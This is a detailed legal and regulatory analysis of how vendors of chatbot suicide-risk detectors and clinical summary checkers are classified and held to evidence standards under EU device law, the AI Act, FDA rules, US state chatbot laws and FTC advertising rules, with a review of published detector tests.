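Removing the clinician does not lower the class. Under wording 3, the chatbot company acts on the result without any medical check, so the output is closer to a final judgment. Rule 22 might also apply if the detector's result automatically changed the treatment that a therapy chatbot gives. That rule puts devices in Class III if their built-in diagnosis largely determines how they treat the patient. In the MDCG's example, software that adapts its own depression treatment based on diagnostic feedback is in Class III, but it is in Class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy.

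The table below applies this reasoning to the worked examples. They include a psychologist's weekly patient list, a redesign that has a fair chance of avoiding device status in the United States.

| Tool and claim | Device in the EU? | Worst plausible result of a wrong output | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, wording 1 | No, if all sales material agrees | Not relevant to status | None |
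| Detector, wording 2 | Probably not for moderators, probably yes for clinicians | A reviewer never sees a dangerous conversation | None, or IIa to IIb |
| Detector, wording 3 | Probably | The operator offers no help and the user dies | IIb or III |
| Detector, wording 4 | Yes | The clinician gets no alert and the patient dies | IIb, possibly III |
| Weekly list for a psychologist | Yes | The psychologist overlooks a patient whose risk is growing | IIa, possibly IIb |
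| Checker, "highlights statements to verify" | Uncertain | A clinician prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic | None, or IIa |
| Checker, "prevents medication errors" | Yes | The same | IIa, possibly IIb |

The checker is in a lower class than the detector, even though an allergic reaction can also kill, because it informs a clinician who has the record and makes the decision. That puts it in the right-hand column of the regulators' table. Adding the claim "No need to reread the summary" would push the checker towards driving care. Read literally, Rule 11 would support a higher class with or without that claim, and the vendor can expect a notified body to raise this.

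### The Commission's new version of Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Rule 11 as part of the wider MDR reform. It said that several requirements are out of proportion to the devices' risks and may lead small companies to delay or withdraw products. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that a Commission official, Al Khayat, said the aim for software was to match the class to the clinical risk and avoid unnecessarily high classes.

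Commentators disagree on how many software devices the change would move to a lower class. The consultancy deGRANDSON, in *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, expects the "vast majority" to move to Class I, where the maker declares conformity without a notified body. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, mentions only "some software" among the products whose class would fall. Others expect most software to stay in Class IIa.

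The draft's wording supports deGRANDSON on the starting point. Today medical software starts in Class IIa and can only move up, apart from the small remainder in Class I. Under the draft, software that "confers a clinical benefit" would start in Class I, but exceptions would raise the class depending on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the output informs or drives clinical management. Much medical software concerns serious diseases, so the prediction of a "vast majority" in Class I goes further than the text.

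The detector would probably gain little, because it looks for a danger of death. The checker is more likely to reach Class I, especially if its vendor sells it for routine notes and the clinician still reads the whole summary.

The trade association COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* criticises the draft because "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. The detector shows why this is fair. The software arguably informs a clinician who gets an alert, reads the messages and decides to phone, but it arguably drives the decisions of one who phones every patient on the alert list. The product is the same, and its maker may not know which kind of clinician will use it. "Risk of causing" is also unclear, because the risk might come from the illness or from a mistake by the software.

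COCIR would keep the patient's situation as a factor and drop both the distinction between informing and driving and the phrase about clinical benefit. It would add oversight by a healthcare professional as a factor. This would be easier to apply, since a maker knows whether it sells to professionals. But COCIR's members make imaging equipment and hospital software, mostly for professional users, so they would benefit from the change. The new factor would also help the summary checker more than a detector that reports to a chatbot company.

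The reform was still unfinished in early December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, had not agreed a position by the summer. On 16 June, health ministers took note of its progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (Council of the EU, 2026). According to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026), governments welcomed the proposal's aims, but the text needed more work before they could agree on a common position.

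The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), dated 25 November, the full Parliament was due to vote in December. The two institutions then have to agree on one text. Until they do, vendors have to classify their products under the current Rule 11.

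### When the AI Act applies as well

The device class also decides whether AI software is "high-risk" under Article 6(1) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. To be high-risk, an AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the MDR, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Software in Class IIa or above meets the second condition because a notified body must assess it, while Class I software normally doesn't.

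High-risk status brings duties on risk management, training data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Many overlap with existing MDR requirements, though the duties on training data go further. In late 2026 the duties did not yet apply to medical devices, but a vendor that begins certification now has to plan for them.

Together, the two laws impose much heavier requirements under wording 3 than under wording 1. Under wording 1, the detector needs no device certificate and isn't high-risk through this route. Under wording 3, it probably needs a notified body, and high-risk status would follow automatically. The AI Act also lists high-risk uses that don't depend on device status, including triage of patients in emergency healthcare. A vendor that sells a detector for sorting emergency patients may therefore face the high-risk duties whatever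 the detector's device class.

Two pending changes could weaken the link. If the new Rule 11 moved a product to Class I, the product would no longer need a notified body and would usually stop being high-risk. The Commission's proposal would also move the medical device rules to a part of Annex I where the high-risk duties do not apply directly to products. Instead, the Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes detailed rules under the product law. The Commission's reason is that applying both laws in parallel could create overlapping requirements and "stifle innovation", according to a recital reproduced in *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), a paper from CPME, an association of European doctors.

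In a separate negotiation over the AI Act, lawmakers reached a deal in May 2026 that keeps medical technologies under the high-risk requirements, according to *MedTech Monthly* (2026), the newsletter of the device makers' association MedTech Europe. The association had wanted a sector-specific approach and said it would now press its case in the MDR reform. The result is hard to predict, because to accept that case, Parliament and the Council would have to reverse in one law what they had just confirmed in another.

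### Writing the statement of purpose

Since so much depends on the intended purpose, the vendor should write it down before it writes any advertising. The MDCG's 2025 draft calls for a statement that covers every medical function and leaves no ambiguity. The most practical advice comes from the UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, in a 2023 guide called *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software as a medical device*. Great Britain has its own device rules, which derive from older EU directives, so a product's class there may differ. The advice on drafting is useful in both places. A good statement covers:

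- the structure and function of the device, including its inputs, its outputs and what they are for;
- the patients for whom the maker intends it;
- the people who will use it, and the skills they need;
- the setting in which they will use it.

If the crisis detector's vendor chose to sell under wording 4, its statement might read as follows:

> The software analyses text conversations between patients and a chatbot that their mental health clinic provides, looking for signs of current suicidal thoughts or plans. When its score passes a fixed threshold, it alerts a licensed clinician and displays the messages that led to the alert. The clinician uses the alert and the patient's record to decide whether to contact the patient. The patients are adults in outpatient care who write in English. The users are clinicians trained in suicide risk assessment. The clinic must have a clinician on duty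 to answer alerts at all hours. The software does not analyse speech or images, and it does not replace a clinical assessment or an emergency service. It misses some patients at risk, so the absence of an alert does not mean that a patient is safe.

This statement makes the detector a device and probably puts it in Class IIb. Leaving out the word "diagnose" doesn't avoid this, because the MDR also covers monitoring and prediction. The vendor has deliberately narrowed the product to adults, English and clinics with staff on duty, which reduces both the evidence it needs and the number of customers it can sell to. Article 7 bars the vendor from suggesting the detector for schools, or for general chatbots with no clinician behind them, until it has extended the stated purpose and passed a new assessment.

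The 90% figure fits better in the instructions and the clinical evaluation, next to a description of the study, than in the statement. The sentence about missed patients should stay because it informs the clinic of a likely risk, as Article 7 requires, and discourages clinicians from taking the absence of an alert as reassurance.

A vendor that prefers wording 1 should write a statement too. The statement could say that the software checks a chatbot's draft replies against the operator's content rules and blocks any that break them, and that the operator should not use it to assess any person's health. The vendor's sales staff then have to keep to that description.

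## When the tool is sold to someone who runs a chatbot or a device

A vendor can hold its own staff to a statement of purpose, but most safety vendors sell to other companies, which write their own advertising. The crisis detector might reach the public inside a general chatbot, a wellness app or a therapy program that doctors prescribe. The vendor's claims and the buyer's claims then both affect regulatory status, usually for different products.

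### Whose claims count

Under US law, the relevant intent is that of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. This is normally the vendor for the detector and the operator for the chatbot that uses it. If a vendor's slides for one customer say that the detector finds suicidal users, the vendor has made a medical claim, even if no chatbot user sees the slides. The slides don't make the chatbot a medical device, because the operator has not adopted the claim.

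The vendor's claims can still mix with the customer's. A vendor that drafts the customer's web copy has helped promote the customer's use of the tool, and so has one that publishes a case study about a clinic that phones the patients the tool flags.

Under the regulation on intended use, a distributor or seller that intends a different use from its supplier's must supply adequate labelling for the new use. A new medical use may also need premarket review, which the company making the claim would have to seek. In the EU, only the manufacturer's own material counts, so a customer's claims can't broaden the vendor's intended purpose.

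### Components, accessories and finished devices

The vendor's duties also depend on how its tool fits into the buyer's product.

| How the vendor sells the tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| As a component that the buyer builds into its own device | The vendor normally has no registration, premarket review or quality system duties | The tool needs no CE marking of its own, and the buyer answers for the whole device |
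| As an accessory for use with another company's device | The tool is a finished device, with a class that depends on its own intended use | The tool must meet the device rules and usually has its own class |
| As a product with its own medical purpose | The tool is a finished device with all the usual duties | The tool is a device, usually in Class IIa or higher |

The US definition of a device includes components, so the FDA keeps some authority over their makers. In practice it places most regulatory duties on the company that makes the finished product. Its quality rules do not apply to component makers, although the agency encourages them to follow the rules where appropriate. Its registration rules also exempt them, unless a component is ready for use and they package or label it for a health-related purpose.

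An accessory supports or extends the performance of another device, which the FDA calls the parent. Working alongside a device is not enough to make a product an accessory. Under the FDA's guidance, for example, a mobile phone that runs medical apps is not an accessory unless its maker specifically intends it for use with a medical device. Similarly, a general reply filter that runs in front of a therapy program is probably not an accessory.

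The EU definition is narrower. The manufacturer must intend the accessory for use with particular devices, either to enable them to serve their purpose or to directly assist their medical function. Software that drives a device or influences its use falls into the same class as that device, so a detector that changes what a therapy program does next could be placed in the program's class.

The FDA notes that one product may combine device functions with decision support that is not a device. Under section 520(o)(2) of the Act, the agency may not regulate the product's non-device software functions as devices, but it may assess how they affect the device functions. A vendor could sell a reply filter and a clinical alert in one package and seek clearance only for the alert. But if the filter hides some messages before they reach the alert, the FDA can assess the filter's effect on the alert.

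### When the buyer changes the purpose

Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), any company takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, modifies the device in a way that may affect compliance, or sells it under its own name without an agreement that keeps the original manufacturer responsible. For example, if the vendor has certified the detector for adult outpatients and a reseller offers it to schools for teenagers, the reseller becomes the manufacturer for that use and needs its own assessment.

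Article 16 covers only products that are already devices. A detector sold under wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies", is not a device, so Article 16 does not apply to a customer that resells it as a suicide-risk test. The customer still becomes a manufacturer, because the MDR's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a device designed or made and markets it under their own name. US law similarly requires a company to register if it sets the specifications for a device that another company makes for it.

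A customer that uses the scores only internally, like the telehealth company that decides which patients to call based on them, is harder to classify because it doesn't sell a detector. The FDA might then return to the vendor and ask whether it adjusted the threshold to help the customer.

A customer that becomes the manufacturer will need details of the training data and test results, which only the vendor has. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that sells under wording 1 should therefore include this disclaimer now.

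### The sale to a general chatbot operator

The operator of a general chatbot wants the detector so that its product doesn't give harmful answers to people in crisis. If the chatbot is not a device, the detector can't be a component or accessory of one, and its status depends on what the vendor says and does. Wording 3, "Identifies users at risk of suicide", would probably make the detector a device in its own right.

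The vendor would struggle to argue that it only supplies a part, because the FDA's definition of a finished device covers any device capable of functioning, whether or not it is packaged. Software that takes in text and returns a risk score can function without the chatbot.

The assumption that general chatbots are not devices may not last. Cooley (2026), commenting on a Pennsylvania complaint involving the companion chatbot company Character.AI, warned operators not to treat the lack of FDA enforcement as settled policy. The firm considers existing law more than sufficient to cover chatbots that diagnose or treat. The legal news service Law360 reports that some legal experts think the FDA is choosing not to oversee them. If the agency began to oversee them, a detector inside such a chatbot could become a component, and the operator would have to explain it in a submission. A vendor that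 made only modest claims would probably face more questions from its customer than from the FDA.

### The sale to a wellness app

The maker of a wellness app has more to lose from the vendor's language because it relies on the FDA's general wellness policy, which would not cover the app if the maker made a screening claim. If the maker repeats wording 3 on the app's download page or in a joint press release, it has made that claim itself.

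Under the rule on multiple functions, the suicide alert could become a device function while the app's mood diary and breathing exercises stayed unregulated. But if the detector reads the diary, the FDA could examine how diary entries affect the alerts. The app's maker chose the wellness policy to avoid dealing with the FDA, and it would now have to do so over the alert. It will probably ask for wording 1 and for a contract that stops the vendor from advertising it as a customer for suicide-risk detection.

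### The sale to the maker of a prescription therapy program

The third customer sells a prescription program that delivers behavioural therapy for depression. The program is already a device, and the FDA places computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders in Class II. With this customer, the vendor can make its strongest claim while having the lightest duties of its own. Wording 4, with its 90% sensitivity figure and its alert to a clinician, describes what the component does inside a finished device, so the customer has to prove the claim to the FDA.

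The program's maker will want the vendor's contract to guarantee access to the training and test data, advance notice of every change and a frozen copy of the classifier. Adding the detector to a program that the FDA has already cleared may require a new submission. In Europe, the notified body that certifies the program can make unannounced visits to important suppliers, which could include a small software company.

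The vendor also has to limit this claim to sales to device manufacturers. If its public website offers the detector to any buyer under wording 4, it is advertising a finished device. A clinic that buys the detector separately to run alongside the therapy program is probably buying an accessory, which needs its own route to market. The vendor can limit the risk by offering this version only to device manufacturers to build into their products, and by giving it a different name from the general filter.

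### Master files for models, and perhaps for guardrails

The program's maker has to tell the FDA how the detector works, but the detector's vendor may not want to reveal its training data to a customer. The FDA already handles this problem with the device master file. A supplier sends the agency confidential information about a component or process, and a device maker with the supplier's permission can then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the contents.

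In August 2026 the FDA suggested using these files for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products. The idea comes from that month's discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no change of policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes what a file might contain:

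- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- its supported uses, known limitations and ways of failing;
- results on health care tests, including results for subgroups of patients;
- its safety guardrails;
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

Filing would be voluntary and would not clear the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also notes that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the model. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, drew a comparison with drug regulation (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The maker of a gel capsule may want to keep its ingredients secret, but the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug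 inside the capsule.

A guardrail vendor could probably do something similar now, because the existing programme covers components generally. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recalls the nearest precedent, in which the FDA's minutes of a 2024 meeting suggested a master file for a model used as a component of another company's device. A vendor that sells to therapy companies would also have a better reason to file than a foundation model developer, because a file might win it customers. The FDA's paper acknowledges that foundation model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and health care is a small part of their business.

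A master file would let the vendor tell the FDA how many suicidal users its detector missed, in which groups, and how the developers labelled the data. It would not help a hospital or chatbot operator choose between detectors, because the information stays confidential. It also would not help with the general chatbot or the wellness app, because their makers submit nothing to the FDA that could refer to the file. The vendor would have to update the file with each new version, so a master file suits a fixed copy of the detector better than a filter that changes every week.

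### What state chatbot laws ask operators to do

Device law gives vendors reasons to avoid claims about suicide risk, but US states are giving operators reasons to demand those claims. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) counted twelve companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Not all of them were in force by late 2026. The table covers five with published start dates.

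| Law | In force from | What the operator must do about suicide risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm that users express, and refer them to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day, in a case by the attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Maintain a protocol that refers such users to crisis services, and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, in suits by people who suffer injury |
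| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Have a protocol for using "evidence-based methods" to detect input that consists of suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | The same amounts, also in private suits |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Use "reasonable methods" to identify expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Action under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
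| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 | For children, refer to crisis services and act on any "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm that the operator determines exists | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; also private suits for actual harm |

Connecticut's law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*.

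These laws cover only some chatbots. New York and Oregon focus on systems that simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal conversation. California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. A wellness app that remembers its users and asks how they feel could easily be covered in all three states. Customer service bots are generally exempt, so their operators have less reason to demand a promise about suicide.

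A New York operator that went 30 days without a protocol could owe $450,000 in penalties. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) require a person to show some injury before suing, which should limit the number of claims. But neither law specifies whether each missed message is a separate violation. The law firm Baker Botts suggests that companies confirm who is liable when detection fails and whether an indemnity covers it. An operator that follows this advice will ask its vendor to promise in writing that the detector finds suicidal users, and to pay if it doesn't.

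### How close the required promise comes to a medical claim

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) concerns suicidal ideation or self-harm "expressed by a user", and Oregon's law refers to input from the user. A vendor can address both with a claim about text, close to wording 2, "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review". Oregon's law also covers intent, which makes this harder, because deciding whether someone means to act requires a judgment about the person.

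California's reference to measuring suicidal ideation sounds more like a clinical test. The clause is in the rules on annual reports, where operators mainly have to count referrals, so it may only require a sound way of counting. An operator's lawyer is unlikely to risk a lawsuit by relying on that reading. Adam's Law goes furthest, because it refers to a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide, which is a prediction about one person. That prediction is very close to "future self-injurious behavior," which an FDA official gave as an example of what mental health diagnostics might predict.

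The demand for evidence can also make a vendor's tool look medical. Davis Polk notes that California does not specify which evidence-based methods are appropriate. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings. A vendor that wants to satisfy the operator will therefore turn to clinical evidence, such as psychologists' ratings, which the FDA could count as a sign of a medical purpose.

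Hanson points to a similar conflict with privacy law. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects algorithmic inferences about a person's mental state as health data. An operator there might have to handle the detector's output as health information while the vendor tells the FDA that the detector gives no information about anyone's health.

### What the state laws do about device status

A state can't exempt a product from federal device law, and the California, New York and Oregon statutes contain no such exemption. The duties in both California laws apply in addition to those in other laws, so an operator that complies with them still has to follow the FDA's rules. Adam's Law also states that it does not require an operator to break federal law. An operator could cite that provision to excuse having no detector, arguing that every good one is an uncleared device. The argument looks weak,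 since the operator could buy a tool that only sorts text or pay people to review conversations.

Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child, unless its maker designed it for that purpose and it is "regulated" by the FDA as a medical device and under the federal health privacy law. The exception depends on the status of the chatbot, so an operator can't qualify by buying a cleared detector. It could cover the prescription therapy program but not the wellness app. It is unclear whether a product counts as regulated if the FDA considers it a device but chooses not to enforce its rules against it.

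The provision probably doesn't prohibit a detector that works in the background, because Adam's Law itself requires operators to respond to threats of suicide. But it might prohibit a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old "You show signs of depression."

Device status has an advantage in Colorado, whose revised general AI law exempts devices that the FDA regulates, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). FDA authorisation might also be the most persuasive way to show an operator that a method is evidence-based. Seeking it could make commercial sense for a vendor with many companion chatbot customers.

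### Writing the promise into a contract

A vendor that doesn't want to seek authorisation can try to give operators a promise that follows the words of the state laws but stays with the text:

> The software detects messages in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The vendor has given the operator the results of its tests on messages that trained reviewers labelled. The operator decides whether a user is in danger and how to respond.

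The vendor could add that the detector found 90 of every 100 messages that the reviewers marked. This claim is safer than saying the detector catches 90% of users at risk, because it describes how well the software sorts messages. It is still risky because "suicidal ideation" is a clinical term, the reviewers may be clinicians, and the FDA has not said how it would treat a tool sold to meet a state mandate. Enforcement against such a tool seems unlikely, since it would leave operators with fewer ways to obey the state law, but a vendor can't point customers or investors to a rule that protects it.

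This contract would not satisfy every operator either. The general chatbot company may accept it for New York and Oregon, where it mainly needs to find the messages and send people to a crisis line. An operator that admits children in California will want help deciding which threats are credible and imminent. It will also want test results it can publish, because its child safety policy must explain how it responds to harm, and audits of the largest operators, due from 2029, will examine how they tested their safeguards. The vendor can leave the decision about each child to the operator's staff, who would need training and would have to be available at night. Alternatively, it can sell a tool that makes the decision itself, but that tool would probably be a medical device.

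## Backing a detection claim with evidence

A vendor's claim that its detector finds 90 of every 100 messages about suicide must be true whether or not the detector is a medical device. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires sellers to have evidence for a claim before they publish it. A vendor can avoid FDA regulation by choosing wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies", but that is also a factual claim and needs its own evidence.

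### What the advertising rules require

The FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance* covers health products, including apps and diagnostic tests. It doesn't have the force of law, but it explains how the staff check an advertisement. They first identify its claims and then look at the evidence for each one.

The FDA considers what the seller intends, while the FTC considers what a reasonable buyer would understand from the whole advertisement, including the product's name and pictures. A seller is as responsible for implied claims as for express ones. If the vendor places wording 2, "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review", beside a photograph of a counsellor phoning a teenager, buyers may well conclude that the tool finds people in danger, and the vendor would need evidence for that too. The same rules apply to claims made at trade shows, in press interviews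 and on social media.

For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means research that experts in the field have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The research must also be sufficient in quality and quantity when considered alongside all the other relevant research. For claims about health benefits, FTC staff generally expect randomised controlled trials on people.

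The research also has to match the product, its users and the claim. In one of the guidance's examples, studies show that a tea improves alertness in people with poor blood circulation to the brain. The seller can't rely on those studies to claim that the tea makes healthy adults more alert. By the same reasoning, a test on adult psychiatric patients wouldn't support a claim about teenagers who use a companion chatbot.

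The guidance doesn't discuss classifiers, so it is unclear whether a crisis detector would need a randomised trial. A trial would be the natural evidence for "Prevents suicides", which is a claim about a health benefit. Wording 3, "Identifies users at risk of suicide", is a claim about detection. Researchers usually test such claims by comparing the tool's results with those of a more reliable method, and the vendor could reasonably argue that the profession accepts this kind of test.

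The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Misguided* that since about 2010 the FTC has tried to impose a standard meant for drugs on products that are not drugs. That may be a fair complaint about vitamins, but a strict standard is easier to defend for a suicide detector. FTC staff say the consequences of a false claim affect how much evidence a seller needs, and a false claim about a suicide detector could be fatal.

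Cautious wording doesn't reduce the need for evidence much. According to the guidance, saying that a product "may" work or "helps" isn't enough, and buyers tend to take "promising" or "preliminary" as praise. A disclaimer can clarify a claim but can't contradict it. In the guidance's example, a phone app claims to treat acne with flashing lights, and a notice directly below the claim, in the same type size, says the app is for entertainment only. The staff consider the notice ineffective, and they would probably think the same of "not for assessing suicide risk" printed under wording 3.

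### Two accuracy figures that led to settlements

The FTC has already acted against Workado, the seller of an AI detector, for advertising that its tool could tell human from AI writing with over 98% accuracy on all types of text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, although customers submitted marketing text. It also alleged that the model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text, barely better than chance.

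The settlement prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must keep that evidence and tell customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order 3-0 after a public comment period.

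A safety vendor could make the same mistake by testing its classifier on therapy conversations and then selling it to a company that runs a role-playing chatbot. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. The firm expects the FTC to want to know how the seller trained and tested the model.

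A Texas case involved software much like what the summary checker would check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' data and drafts clinical notes inside hospitals' record systems. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patients' data in real time. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is a statement the model makes up. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

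Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. If it advertises a measure of its AI's performance, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the product. It must also tell customers about its products' known limits and misuses that could harm people. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one.

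Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court examined the figures, so the case doesn't establish that they were wrong. But it suggests that selling only to businesses offers little protection from consumer law. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* points out that the attorney general applied such a law even though Pieces marketed to other businesses, as most safety vendors do.

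The figures would have been hard to interpret even if correct. A rate of 0.001% is one in 100,000, so Pieces gave the same number for "critical" and "severe" errors. A hospital can't tell from the number alone whether the rate is per summary, sentence or word, or who decides that an error is critical.

Proving such a low rate also takes a lot of testing. As a rule of thumb, a tester who finds no errors in *n* items can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To support "below one in 100,000", Pieces would need to check about 300,000 items and find no critical errors. If the items were summaries and a clinician took five minutes to check each one, the work would take 25,000 hours.

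The summary checker's vendor could make a more modest claim, such as "marks 95% of unsupported statements". It should then publish how many summaries it tested, which hospitals' records they came from, who decided which statements were unsupported, and how many correct statements the checker marked by mistake.

### How makers have tested tools for suicide risk

Makers of mental health tools have published tests that give more detail than these advertisements do, but each maker's own staff ran its tests, and none of the conversations in them came from a real patient.

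Verily, the health technology company owned by Google's parent, has built a guardrail that prompts a large language model to decide whether a message signals a crisis. If so, the guardrail assigns the message to one or more of eight crisis types, including suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) report the company's test in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*.

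Language models wrote 1,800 test messages, half of them about crises, and two clinicians labelled them. The researchers also used 794 mental health messages from a public NVIDIA dataset. Two clinicians rechecked those labels and changed about 7%. The table compares Verily's guardrail with general-purpose tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Specificity is the share of non-crisis messages that a tool does not flag.

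| Tool | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's guardrail | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

Verily's messages were fairly easy to sort. Half were crisis messages, and about 91% of those stated the danger outright, as in "I want to kill myself". The other half dealt with matters such as appointments, insurance and diet. These messages don't test whether the guardrail can tell a suicidal person from someone who is sad or mentions a past attempt. The guardrail's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% on Verily's messages to 14.1% on NVIDIA's.

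Neither OpenAI's model nor NVIDIA's tool covers all of Verily's crisis types, such as neglect, so the overall figures understate how well they find suicidal users. On Verily's suicide messages alone, Verily's guardrail caught 94.4% and OpenAI's model 67.5%, which is a smaller lead but still a large one. The second dataset may favour NVIDIA, because it includes messages that NVIDIA used to train its tool.

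Nelson and colleagues conclude that their guardrail "detects and categorizes subtle crisis signals". That is a strong claim, because only about 80 of the 900 crisis messages in their test were ambiguous. Indirect messages are where tools are likely to fail. In a small pilot, Keskin gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 60 short clinical vignettes. The model answered "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" with a passage on the biology and culture of dying.

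Nelson and colleagues are more careful about how people should use the guardrail. They write that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use, that a person should review the alerts, and that the guardrail needs validation on patient data before healthcare companies deploy it. Verily paid for the study, and eight of the nine authors, including both clinicians who labelled the first set of messages, work for the company and own shares in it.

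Sword Health tested its MindGuard classifier on messages from psychologists playing patients. These were harder to classify because even the safe messages talked about depression and trauma. When set to catch 90% of the risky messages, the larger version of MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, compared with 6.6% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 8.4% for a much larger safety model from OpenAI.

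The 90% is based on only about 42 risky messages. The classifier caught about 38 of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 78% to 96%. About half of the risky messages concerned harm to other people, which leaves some 20 about self-harm. Farinhas and colleagues also set the threshold using the test messages themselves, whereas a vendor has to set it before seeing its customers' conversations.

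The psychologists who labelled the messages didn't agree very well about risk either. All three chose the same label for 94.4% of the messages, but most of the messages were plainly safe. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.57.

Farinhas and colleagues then gathered the sort of evidence that wording 1 needs by testing whether the classifier makes a chatbot safer. In 725 conversations, a language model played a patient who moved from everyday worries to a crisis. One of the chatbots carried on as normal in 25.1% of its conversations without a classifier and in 7.6% with the smaller version of MindGuard.

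However, the chatbot in that comparison ran on GLM-4.6, a language model that also judged the results. GLM-4.6 had also written the patients' lines in MindGuard's training data and labelled that data, so any blind spot in the model could affect both the classifier and its score. The researchers call this part of the work illustrative. Sword's disclaimer that MindGuard is not for diagnosis fits the evidence, since the tests compared it with psychologists' opinions of messages, not with anyone's diagnosis.

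VERA-MH is an evaluation that anyone can run on a chatbot to see how it responds to users at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user and another scores the chatbot's behaviour. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked whether the scores agree with clinicians' judgments. Most of the researchers work at Spring Health, a mental health company that helped develop the evaluation, and its clinicians did the rating.

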